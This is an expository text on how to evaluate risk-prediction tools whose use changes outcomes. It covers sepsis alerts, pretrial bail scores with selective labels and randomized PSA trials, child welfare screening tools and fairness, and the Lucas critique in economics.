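Before choosing among these designs, a hospital may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose giving each person a random prediction of "yes" or "no" and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The predictions are randomized because groups formed by a real model's predictions would differ from the start.

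If the outcome occurs with probability $\alpha_0$ after a "no" and $\alpha_1$ after a "yes", the paper estimates the number of people needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, as

$$N=3.84\times\frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. For probabilities of 20% and 15%, this gives 444 people per group. For 20% and 18%, it gives nearly 3,000. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because the expected result only just reaches significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would need about twice as many people.

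Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data ($p=0.014$), but they found no effect in the women's ($p=0.87$). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000. An item's position on a page also only loosely resembles a prediction about a person.

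In a hospital, random predictions would give doctors false information about their patients. It is safer to withhold the score from doctors for a random hold-out set of patients, then compare their outcomes with those of patients whose doctors see the real score. Either comparison can miss effects that cancel out, for example if predictions help some patients and harm as many others. Even a clear effect on outcomes would not show that the predicted untreated risks are accurate.

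### Accurate predictions that help nobody

Checking a model's predictions cannot replace a trial of its use. A model can estimate untreated risk perfectly and still not help patients, because doctors may already know what it predicts, ignore its alerts, or have no effective treatment to offer. Even a model that overestimates everyone's risk could help patients if it prompts doctors to use a good treatment they had been neglecting.

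The Epic Sepsis Model shows that impressive accuracy can be of little practical use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors were already worried. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts.

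The evidence for TREWS is better. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* links the system to antibiotics being given 1.85 hours sooner. But the mortality comparison includes only patients who had alerts, and clinicians decided which alerts to act on. They may have been slower on understaffed wards, where patients would have done worse anyway. Some of the 3.3 points could reflect such differences if the analysis didn't fully adjust for them.

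The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies the TREWS study as a cohort study, not a randomised trial. Only three of the 11 studies it covers examined what happened in practice rather than accuracy alone, and only one of those three was randomised. In that trial, conducted in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alerts sped up treatment, but it does not by itself show that more patients survived.

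Researchers can measure a model's benefit directly by randomising which doctors see its predictions and then comparing patients' outcomes. Randomising whole wards or practices is often better, because a doctor who sees alerts for half her patients may start treating the others differently. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial of a model for emergency admissions that used a stepped-wedge design, in which practices start using the model at different times, in random order. Practices still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every practice eventually gets the model.

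A random hold-out set can be used to test both accuracy, by comparing predicted with observed outcomes inside the set, and benefit, by comparing its outcomes with everyone else's. But a set large enough to test accuracy may be too small to test benefit. In the pre-eclampsia example, the score would lower the rate of disease by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and with 10,271 held-out women, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 points.

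## How do pretrial tools estimate what detained people would have done if released?

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Many American courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released. Detention is the treatment and release is the untreated state, so the score should estimate $P(Y_0=1\mid X)$, where $Y_0$ is the outcome if the judge releases the defendant.

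Court records contain $Y_0$ only for people whom judges released. They lack it for the people judges considered riskiest, because detention prevents the outcome. Statisticians call the problem *selective labels* when data contain the outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions. The term comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that used bail as its main example.

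Recording detained people as having "no new arrest" would train the model to rate the most worrying defendants as safe, as happened with the asthmatic patients. Leaving them out assumes that they would have behaved like released people with the same records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a third option, suggested by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which is to assume that defendants of a kind judges consistently detain would have offended. But if the judges share a prejudice, the model will be trained to treat it as fact. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in these outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

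Defendants can also be released under different conditions. A judge may set cash bail, an amount the defendant must pay to go free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that a defendant who can't raise the money may stay in jail, while one who pays has a financial reason to return to court. The record of a defendant who paid doesn't show what they would have done if released without bail.

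A court is unlikely to release defendants at random to see who offends, whereas a hospital can hide a score from some doctors at random. For pretrial tools, researchers instead use the fact that some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others.

### The contraction method

Suppose three judges each get 1,000 similar cases:

| Judge | Released | Misconduct among those released | Rate |
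|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 98 | 14% |
| Middle | 800 | 128 | 16% |
| Lenient | 900 | 162 | 18% |

Detaining more people usually reduces misconduct, so a strict judge's lower misconduct rate doesn't show better judgement. A fair comparison between an algorithm and a judge has to use the same release rate for both.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The researcher ranks them by the algorithm's score and removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if a court had detained them too. If 76 of those 200 had committed misconduct, 86 cases remain among the other 700, a rate of 12.3%. The strict judge also released 700 people, but their misconduct rate was 14%, so the algorithm selected the additional 200 detentions better than the strict judge did.

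The calculation uses only recorded outcomes, but it can't test detaining fewer people than the lenient judge did, or the same number. It also tests a combination of judge and algorithm, because the lenient judge chose the first 100 people to detain. If that judge was unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the algorithm will look better than it is. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats judge assignment as an instrumental variable.

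### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use the differences between judges to estimate the average risk if everyone went free. Let $R_j$ be the proportion of defendants whom judge $j$ releases, and $M_j$ the misconduct rate among them. The simplest version fits a straight line,

$$M_j=a+bR_j \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \widehat{E[Y_0]}=a+b$$

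because a judge with $R_j=1$ would release everyone and see the average of $Y_0$. In the example, the misconduct rate rises by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so the line reaches 20% at full release. That means 200 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct. The lenient judge released 162 of them, so the other 38 must be among the 100 people whom that judge detained.

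The method works only if the judges' cases are alike on average. If one judge works the night shift and sees more serious arrests, researchers have to compare judges within the same court and shift. Judges must also affect misconduct only through the decision to release. This condition fails if, for example, lenient judges also order closer supervision.

The straight line is a further assumption. Without it, anywhere from none to all of the lenient judge's 100 detainees might have committed misconduct, so the worst-case bounds from earlier put the average risk between 16.2% and 26.2%. If 60 of them would have, the average risk is 22.2%, not the extrapolated 20%. The extrapolation will also be too low if lenient judges are better at spotting dangerous people, because that flattens the line. The uncertainty is smaller when some judges release nearly everyone.

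The online appendix by Arnold and colleagues includes a placebo test of the extrapolation. Such a test can use a characteristic recorded for every defendant, such as whether they have a previous conviction. The researcher extrapolates its frequency from released defendants alone, then compares the estimate with the true frequency among all defendants.

Researchers can also use the average risk to calculate how often a judge releases people who would behave the same way. In the example, the strict judge released 98 of the 200 people who would commit misconduct (49%) and 602 of the 800 who would not (75%). Calculating these rates separately by race lets researchers compare defendants with the same $Y_0$. Arnold and colleagues found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges treating defendants with the same $Y_0$ differently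 by race.

The extrapolation estimates a group's average risk, not each defendant's. A developer could repeat it separately for people with each kind of record, but would soon have too few cases per judge.

### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. Using records of about 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, they trained a machine-learning model on the outcomes of those who were released. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, they could compare the model with judges of different leniency.

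In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, which is the risk New York's judges base their decisions on, according to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*.

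These figures require stronger assumptions than contraction does, because an algorithm that replaces judges entirely would release some people whom even lenient judges detained, and nobody observed what those people would have done after release.

Judges see things that the records lack, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If they use this information to release the safer people, the algorithm will underestimate the risk of the people they detained. Contraction reduces this error because it compares the algorithm with judges on observed outcomes, but it doesn't remove it entirely, since there are no observed outcomes for people whom every judge would detain.

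Judges may also have other aims, such as detaining someone who seems violent but is likely to return to court, or avoiding decisions that widen racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they measured, but a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children.

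Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). How much better an algorithm would do is less certain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges act on unrecorded information, the data give only a range for an algorithm's performance. A single estimate requires exchangeability and positivity.

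### Showing the score at random

The New York simulation also assumes that the court follows the algorithm, but in practice judges see a score and decide for themselves. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula then turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

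From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court officials who decide on bail, called commissioners, saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff gave cases numbers in order of arrival, which made the assignment essentially random. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the decisions were:

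| | Release without payment | Bail up to $500 | Higher bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner saw the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Commissioner did not | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Before their cases ended, 28% of all defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group had a new arrest or similar recorded offence, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were also no significant differences in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

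One explanation Griffin and colleagues suggest is that the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. This evidence comes only from defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, so it has the selective labels problem too. If commissioners detained the high scorers who worried them most, the high scorers they released would look safer than high scorers as a whole.

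The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect, so even an accurate score would not have helped much. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if given low bail, for example. If these people are spread evenly, even the 13-point increase in bail at a score of 5 would prevent fewer than one offence per 100 defendants. A trial would need more than 100,000 hearings to detect such a small effect reliably.

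### Counting mistakes without seeing them

Rearrest rates alone don't show whether the PSA helped commissioners make better decisions. Researchers have to count both mistaken releases and needless bail, where the person would have behaved well without it. Nobody can see which bail decisions were needless, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial can still reveal whether the score changed the number of needless decisions.

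Let $D=1$ mean cash bail and $D=0$ release without payment. Randomisation makes the proportion of people with $Y_0=0$ the same in both groups, so any fall in needless bail must appear as a rise in successful releases:

$$P_{\text{score}}(D=1,Y_0=0)-P_{\text{no score}}(D=1,Y_0=0)$$
$$=P_{\text{no score}}(D=0,Y_0=0)-P_{\text{score}}(D=0,Y_0=0)$$

The second line contains only people whom the court released without payment, whose outcomes are on record. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, commissioners release 740, of whom 585 behave well and 155 do not. With it, they release 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. Commissioners using the score therefore make 15 fewer needless bail decisions and five fewer mistaken releases, although the total number of needless bail decisions remains unknown.

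This argument holds even if commissioners act on unrecorded information. But it assumes that the score affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision, and that seeing the score in one case doesn't change a commissioner's decisions in others. To make the second assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, 1,891 cases from an early part of the trial. They found no significant change in the number of mistakes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases in how they respond to a score, and studies how these biases would alter the trial's estimate of the score's effect on decisions.

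They also asked what would happen if the court always followed the PSA. Among the 943 defendants whose commissioner did not see the score, 195 got release without payment although the PSA recommended bail. Their outcomes show how often the bail it recommended would have been needless. Another 89 got bail although the PSA recommended release, so their $Y_0$ is missing. Because this group is fairly small, the worst-case bounds are narrow enough to show that following the PSA would have led to more needless bail.

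Whether that makes the PSA worse depends on how a court weighs the two mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found clear evidence in favour of the commissioners if a needless bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For violent offences, the threshold was 0.35. They found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 that clearly favoured the PSA. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its decisions included more needless bail than the commissioners' did. This result is weak evidence about newer models or models with access to the full case file.

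### A second trial in Utah

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed another randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first-arrest cases from four Utah counties. The PSA recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, but judges released only 18% without bail when they didn't see it and 24% when they did. In Dane County, commissioners released about three-quarters of defendants whether or not they saw the PSA, and when they disagreed with it, its recommendation was usually harsher than their decision. The PSA's scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but its recommendations depend on local rules, and judges' habits differ. A trial in one place is therefore a poor guide to how the tool will change decisions elsewhere.

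The Utah data are also unusual because judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. The judge could not have noticed a defendant's manner or a family in the courtroom, so exchangeability is plausible. Most of the detail in these files comes from the arresting officer's written account, which Imai and colleagues used a language model to turn into numerical variables.

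Imai and colleagues argue that even an accurate score for $Y_0$ is not enough to decide on bail, because the judge also needs to know how much bail would change the risk. They therefore propose a "triage score" that covers the outcomes under each possible decision. They have not built one for courts to use, but they used the trial to compare decisions under different value judgments. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it, because seeing the PSA made judges more lenient.

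### What does a new arrest measure?

In Utah, "new criminal activity" means that police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence punishable by jail. This measure depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit a new offence in each of two districts, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are 10% and 5%, so a model trained on arrests will give people from the first district twice the predicted risk for the same behaviour.

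Neither contraction nor extrapolation removes this error, because both estimate how often police would have arrested the detained people, and assigning judges randomly doesn't make policing equal. The correction for recording errors described earlier would help, but it requires knowing what proportion of offences police detect in each district. Conditions of release, such as weekly check-ins, may also change that proportion.

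The same problem affects studies of whether scores are fair. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) describes the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often. If police there were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, more of the white defendants with no new arrest would have offended undetected. Any high scores they had received would be counted as errors even though they were right, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. Wrongful arrests of Black defendants could also distort the comparison by removing innocent people from the group of Black defendants with no new arrest.

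Failure to appear depends less on policing, but it combines different behaviors. The Utah study counts a failure to appear when a court issues an arrest warrant over a missed date, whether the defendant fled the state or forgot the hearing. Jail would prevent both, but a text message reminder might be enough for a defendant who would otherwise forget.

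## How do child welfare tools estimate risk without an investigation?

American child welfare agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Investigation is the treatment, so the untreated risk is the probability of a bad outcome without an investigation. A court can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but an agency can observe whether a second call comes after either screening decision. Because an investigation may change whether that call comes, the records of investigated children don't directly show what would have happened without one.

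Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) at this stage since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. It uses a family's past contact with child welfare, courts, jail and other county services, but not race. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score in the household. The score informs decisions only on calls about neglect and similar risks, because state law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse.

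The highest and lowest scores also set a default decision. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default is "screen in" if the score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, and "screen out" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override the default, and investigators never see the score.

The county was still using the tool in December 2025, when StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only a handful of agencies had adopted the technology. The federal government wants more agencies to adopt it. The Administration for Children and Families endorsed such models, including for hotline screening, in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). It then awarded $6 million to ten states, tribes and other jurisdictions for three-year predictive analytics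 pilots, which StateScoop expected to begin on September 30, 2026.

### Removal or another call?

The AFST estimates the probability that a court will order a child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. This is a risk with treatment, $P(Y_1=1\mid X)$. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years.

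Children can be in danger without being removed from their homes. Suppose investigators visit 100 families in which a parent's drinking endangers the children, and treatment for the parent solves the problem in 90 of them. Courts remove the children from the other ten. A model trained to predict removal would estimate a 10% risk for such families, although all 100 needed help. As with the asthmatic patients, the families who benefit most from the intervention get low risk scores.

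Coston and colleagues predicted re-referral, which is another call to the hotline within six months, because the county records these calls whether or not it investigated the first one. A developer can't use removal from home to estimate risk without an investigation, because the records contain no removals that happened without one. A child whose call the county screens out can be removed only if a later call leads to an investigation.

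Re-referral, meaning another call about the same child, is a poor measure of harm because people may repeatedly report a safe child or fail to report one in danger. The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicted both re-referral and removal from the home. The county dropped re-referral because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

### Two models and three tests

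Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, each with over 1,000 recorded characteristics. They trained two random forests, which are machine-learning models that average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the ordinary model on all the calls, so it estimates the risk of re-referral under the county's usual decisions. To estimate the risk without an investigation, they trained the counterfactual model only on calls the county screened out.

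They tested both models on separate calls in three ways, which led to different conclusions:

| Test | Which model ranks calls better? | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Ordinary | Ordinary model looks right, counterfactual model looks too high |
| Screened-out calls only | Neither | Similar |
| Doubly robust estimate of outcomes without investigation | Counterfactual | Counterfactual model looks right, ordinary model looks too low |

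The second test leaves out the investigated families, for whom the ordinary model does worst. As in the 1,000-person example, only the third test estimates how well each model predicts untreated risk across all the calls.

However, the third test isn't independent of the model it favours. Coston and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with the counterfactual model's own predictions, then corrected them using weighted outcomes from screened-out calls. They think exchangeability is plausible because the records capture most of what screeners use. If screeners also act on something they hear on the phone but don't record, neither the model nor the correction will account for it.

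Coston and colleagues therefore checked whether, among investigated calls, the predicted risk of re-referral also identified children who were placed outside the home. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.49), slightly worse than random ranking, compared with 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) for the counterfactual model.

The county screened in about half of all calls for investigation. If it had investigated the same proportion but chosen the calls that the ordinary model scored highest, it would have caught only about 50% of the cases that ended in placement, about the same as choosing calls at random. The counterfactual model would have caught 73%. The gap was even larger for families whom the county accepted for services.

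### What can social workers' decisions confirm?

Social workers make up to three decisions about a family: whether to investigate, whether to offer services, and whether to place a child outside the home. If they judge risk well, predicted risk should be highest for the children they place and lowest for those screened out without an investigation. The counterfactual model's predictions followed this order. The ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than in any other group, so a county that followed it would tend to ignore the families its staff had considered most in need.

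This is good evidence against using the ordinary model to choose whom to investigate, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model is right. The comparison tests only the order of the groups, which would stay the same if every predicted risk were halved. Staff judgements also affect both sides of the comparison, because the models' inputs include the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. If staff overestimate the danger in some kinds of family, a model that also overestimates it will match their judgements.

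The ordinary model's low scores for families whose children are placed in foster care may accurately predict re-referral under the county's usual decisions, even though the resulting ranking is odd. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first call, so a second call about that home is less likely.

### When equal error rates are unfair

Fairness studies often compare error rates between groups. One common measure is the false positive rate, the proportion of people without the outcome whom the model flagged as high-risk. If researchers use recorded outcomes, they count a flagged person as a false positive even when treatment prevented the outcome.

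Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without tutoring. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without tutoring. The model flags exactly those students. Twenty of the flagged boys get tutoring and pass, so 80 boys pass in total, 20 of whom were flagged. The recorded false positive rate is 25% for boys and zero for girls, even though the model correctly predicted who would fail without tutoring in both groups.

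The same thing would happen if both boys and girls attended but the tutor could teach only boys effectively. A gap in recorded error rates can therefore come from differences in who gets the treatment or in who benefits from it.

Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the model flags a person, and let $G$ be the person's group. If treatment sometimes prevents the outcome and never causes it, then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,G)=(1-s_G)\,P(\hat Y=1\mid Y_0=0,G)+s_G\,P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{prevented},G)$$

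where $s_G$ is the proportion of people without the recorded outcome who avoided it only because of treatment. For the boys, $s_G$ is 20/80, and the model flagged all of those 20, which gives 25%. When $s_G$ differs between groups, equal error rates on recorded outcomes can hide unequal error rates on untreated outcomes.

Coston and colleagues prove that equality between groups on recorded outcomes implies equality on untreated outcomes only if a particular balance between the groups holds. It holds if, among other things, treatment is unrelated to group for people with the same prediction and the same untreated outcome $Y_0$, and both groups do equally well with treatment. The researchers consider this unlikely in child welfare, where research suggests that agencies intervene more often with some racial groups even at the same risk.

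Equalising recorded error rates can increase disparities between groups. In a simulation, Coston and colleagues gave two groups the same untreated risk but treated 71% of one and 40% of the other. People who would have had the outcome without treatment initially had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. A standard method for equalising the recorded rates lowered that average to 0.42 in the group treated more often and 0.36 in the group treated less often. If treatment went to people with high scores, the group already treated less often would receive an even smaller share of it.

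In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated by race when compared with recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to get an intervention that reduced their risk. On the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for Black and white families, while the ordinary model underestimated risk for both.

### Do the scores protect children?

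Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams deciding whether to investigate could see the score for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest. A household normally stayed in the same group if someone called about it again. Like the AFST, the tool predicted removal within two years, but the researchers judged its effect by hospital visits, which are recorded whether or not anyone investigates.

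Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries ($p=0.068$). An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower ($p=0.046$). Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds in advance but not how to combine them. All six kinds were less frequent in the group with scores, but the evidence that the score reduced harm is only moderately strong.

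The score had no detectable effect on re-referrals or removals. The trial was too small to measure the effect on removals well, with only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change. Re-referrals from police fell by 12.5% and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, though chance could explain both changes. If the fall in injuries is real, re-referral is a poor measure of whether children are safer.

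Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of the healthier ones, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams time searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. The teams may also have considered how much an investigation would help, which a risk score does not predict.

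A second trial gave the score to supervisors of investigations already under way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later referrals. Part of that reduction could reflect more children living away from home. Baron describes the model in StateScoop as predicting removal, so the extra placements would also make its high scores look more accurate. Retraining the model on these cases could create the kind of self-fulfilling loop described earlier.

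Allegheny has no randomised trial of the AFST. The first evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted screening as more accurate if more investigations led to further action and fewer screened-out children had another call within two months. This definition uses the agency's later decisions as evidence that its screening decision was right.

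Their second evaluation, which the county summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with 20,000 from afterwards. The county investigated more high-risk calls and fewer low-risk ones. Later referrals fell for the calls the tool covered but rose for the abuse reports that the county must always investigate. Removals fell significantly for the calls the tool covered, and by a smaller, non-significant amount for the others. But this difference in significance does not establish that the two changes differ. The later period also included the first year of the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies.

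After the county introduced the tool, the proportion of investigations that led to services fell by 20%. It fell by 18% for mandatory investigations too, so the tool probably wasn't the main cause.

Staff don't simply follow the scores. In the AFST's first year, a fault made the system display some wrong scores. According to the county's 2024 summary, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found from transcripts of discussions that caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores but ignored those in the middle. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, often because they thought it gave too much weight to a family's history.

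### Poverty, surveillance and race

One objection is that the system that uses the score also decides which children to remove. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question of whether the tool just predicts "child welfare system decision-making". If courts remove children from poor families more readily, a model trained on removals will give those families higher scores. Grimon and Mills reply that foster care is one of the firmer signs of severe concern among the outcomes an agency records. In their trial's control group, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment. The score therefore carries some information about harm, but this doesn't show that it is equally accurate for families in different circumstances.

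The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to the child welfare system itself, arguing in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) that agencies treat problems such as insecure housing and low wages as the failings of parents. StateScoop cites a United Nations report that found that neglect allegations account for more than 75% of American children taken into foster care, and that many of these allegations stem from poverty. The data add to the problem because a family that relies on public services leaves a trace in county records, while one that pays for private drug treatment may not. Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power came from past contact with child welfare, so an investigation that finds nothing could still raise a family's next score.

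The developers respond that screeners could already look up nearly all of this information, and that the tool only summarises it. That is a fair defence against the charge that the tool gives screeners new powers to inspect families, but it doesn't address what the records leave out or whether the county should hold them.

An Associated Press article published by the Pulitzer Center reported that Carnegie Mellon University research found the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations in its early years. The ACLU's 2023 analysis, *The Devil is in the Details*, found higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents.

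Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compare racial gaps before and after screeners began using the tool. Before 2016, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. They estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. These estimates assume that the gaps would have stayed the same without the tool. For screening, trends before 2016 are consistent with that assumption.

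They also compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which is close to comparing children with the same $Y_0$. Before the county adopted the tool, the gap between these children was 8.8 to 10.5 points, so differences in risk explained little of the overall gap. It narrowed afterward, mainly among high-risk calls.

In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills estimate that the score roughly halved racial and other disparities in harm, but the reductions are not statistically significant, and the sample included only about 170 Black children. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant result, which they have since traced to a software error.

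The critics and the developers can both be right about Allegheny, because cutting an 11-point gap by 3.3 points still leaves the county more than seven points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child.

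## Why can an economic forecast fail when policy changes?

A central bank sets an interest rate for a whole economy, whereas courts and child welfare agencies decide one case at a time. Firms and households act partly on what they expect the bank to do next, so if it changes its policy, they may change their behaviour in ways that past data don't show.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used this point to attack the large forecasting models of the time, and economists now call the argument the Lucas critique. Economists used these models to compare policies. They estimated how spending, output and prices had moved in the past, then fed in a different policy and simulated the result. Lucas wrote such a model as

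$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ contains the parameters estimated from the data. The simulation changes $x_t$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ reflects people's decision rules, such as how much a household spends out of its income. The best rule depends on what people expect policy to be, so a new policy changes $\theta$ as well.

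### When people come to expect inflation

Suppose output rises by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. In Lucas's explanation, a seller who sees her own price rise can't tell whether demand for her product has grown or all prices are going up. When inflation is higher than expected, sellers mistake some of it for extra demand and produce more. With $\pi$ for inflation and $\pi^e$ for expected inflation, output differs from its normal level by

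$$0.5\,(\pi-\pi^e)$$

Inflation varies around 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to output and actual inflation gets $0.5\pi-1$, which matches the data well. According to this line, 6% inflation raises output by 2 points. It does so at first, while people still expect 2%, but the gain falls to zero once they expect 6%.

The policy change ended the relation between output and actual inflation but not the one between output and unexpected inflation. The economist could not have told the two relations apart using data from the 2% years, because expected inflation never changed in that period. Lucas points out that adding past inflation rates to the equation would not improve its fit, so the economist would find no sign of the problem in the data. Surprise inflation of 6% and expected inflation of 6% are in effect different treatments, so consistency fails. Positivity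 also fails, because the records contain no years of expected 6% inflation.

Even the surviving relation can change. In Lucas's model, the 0.5 comes from

$$\beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and $\beta$ measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their product. If $\beta=1$ and the two variances are equal, the result is 0.5. If erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, it falls to 0.25, because sellers learn to put most price rises down to general inflation.

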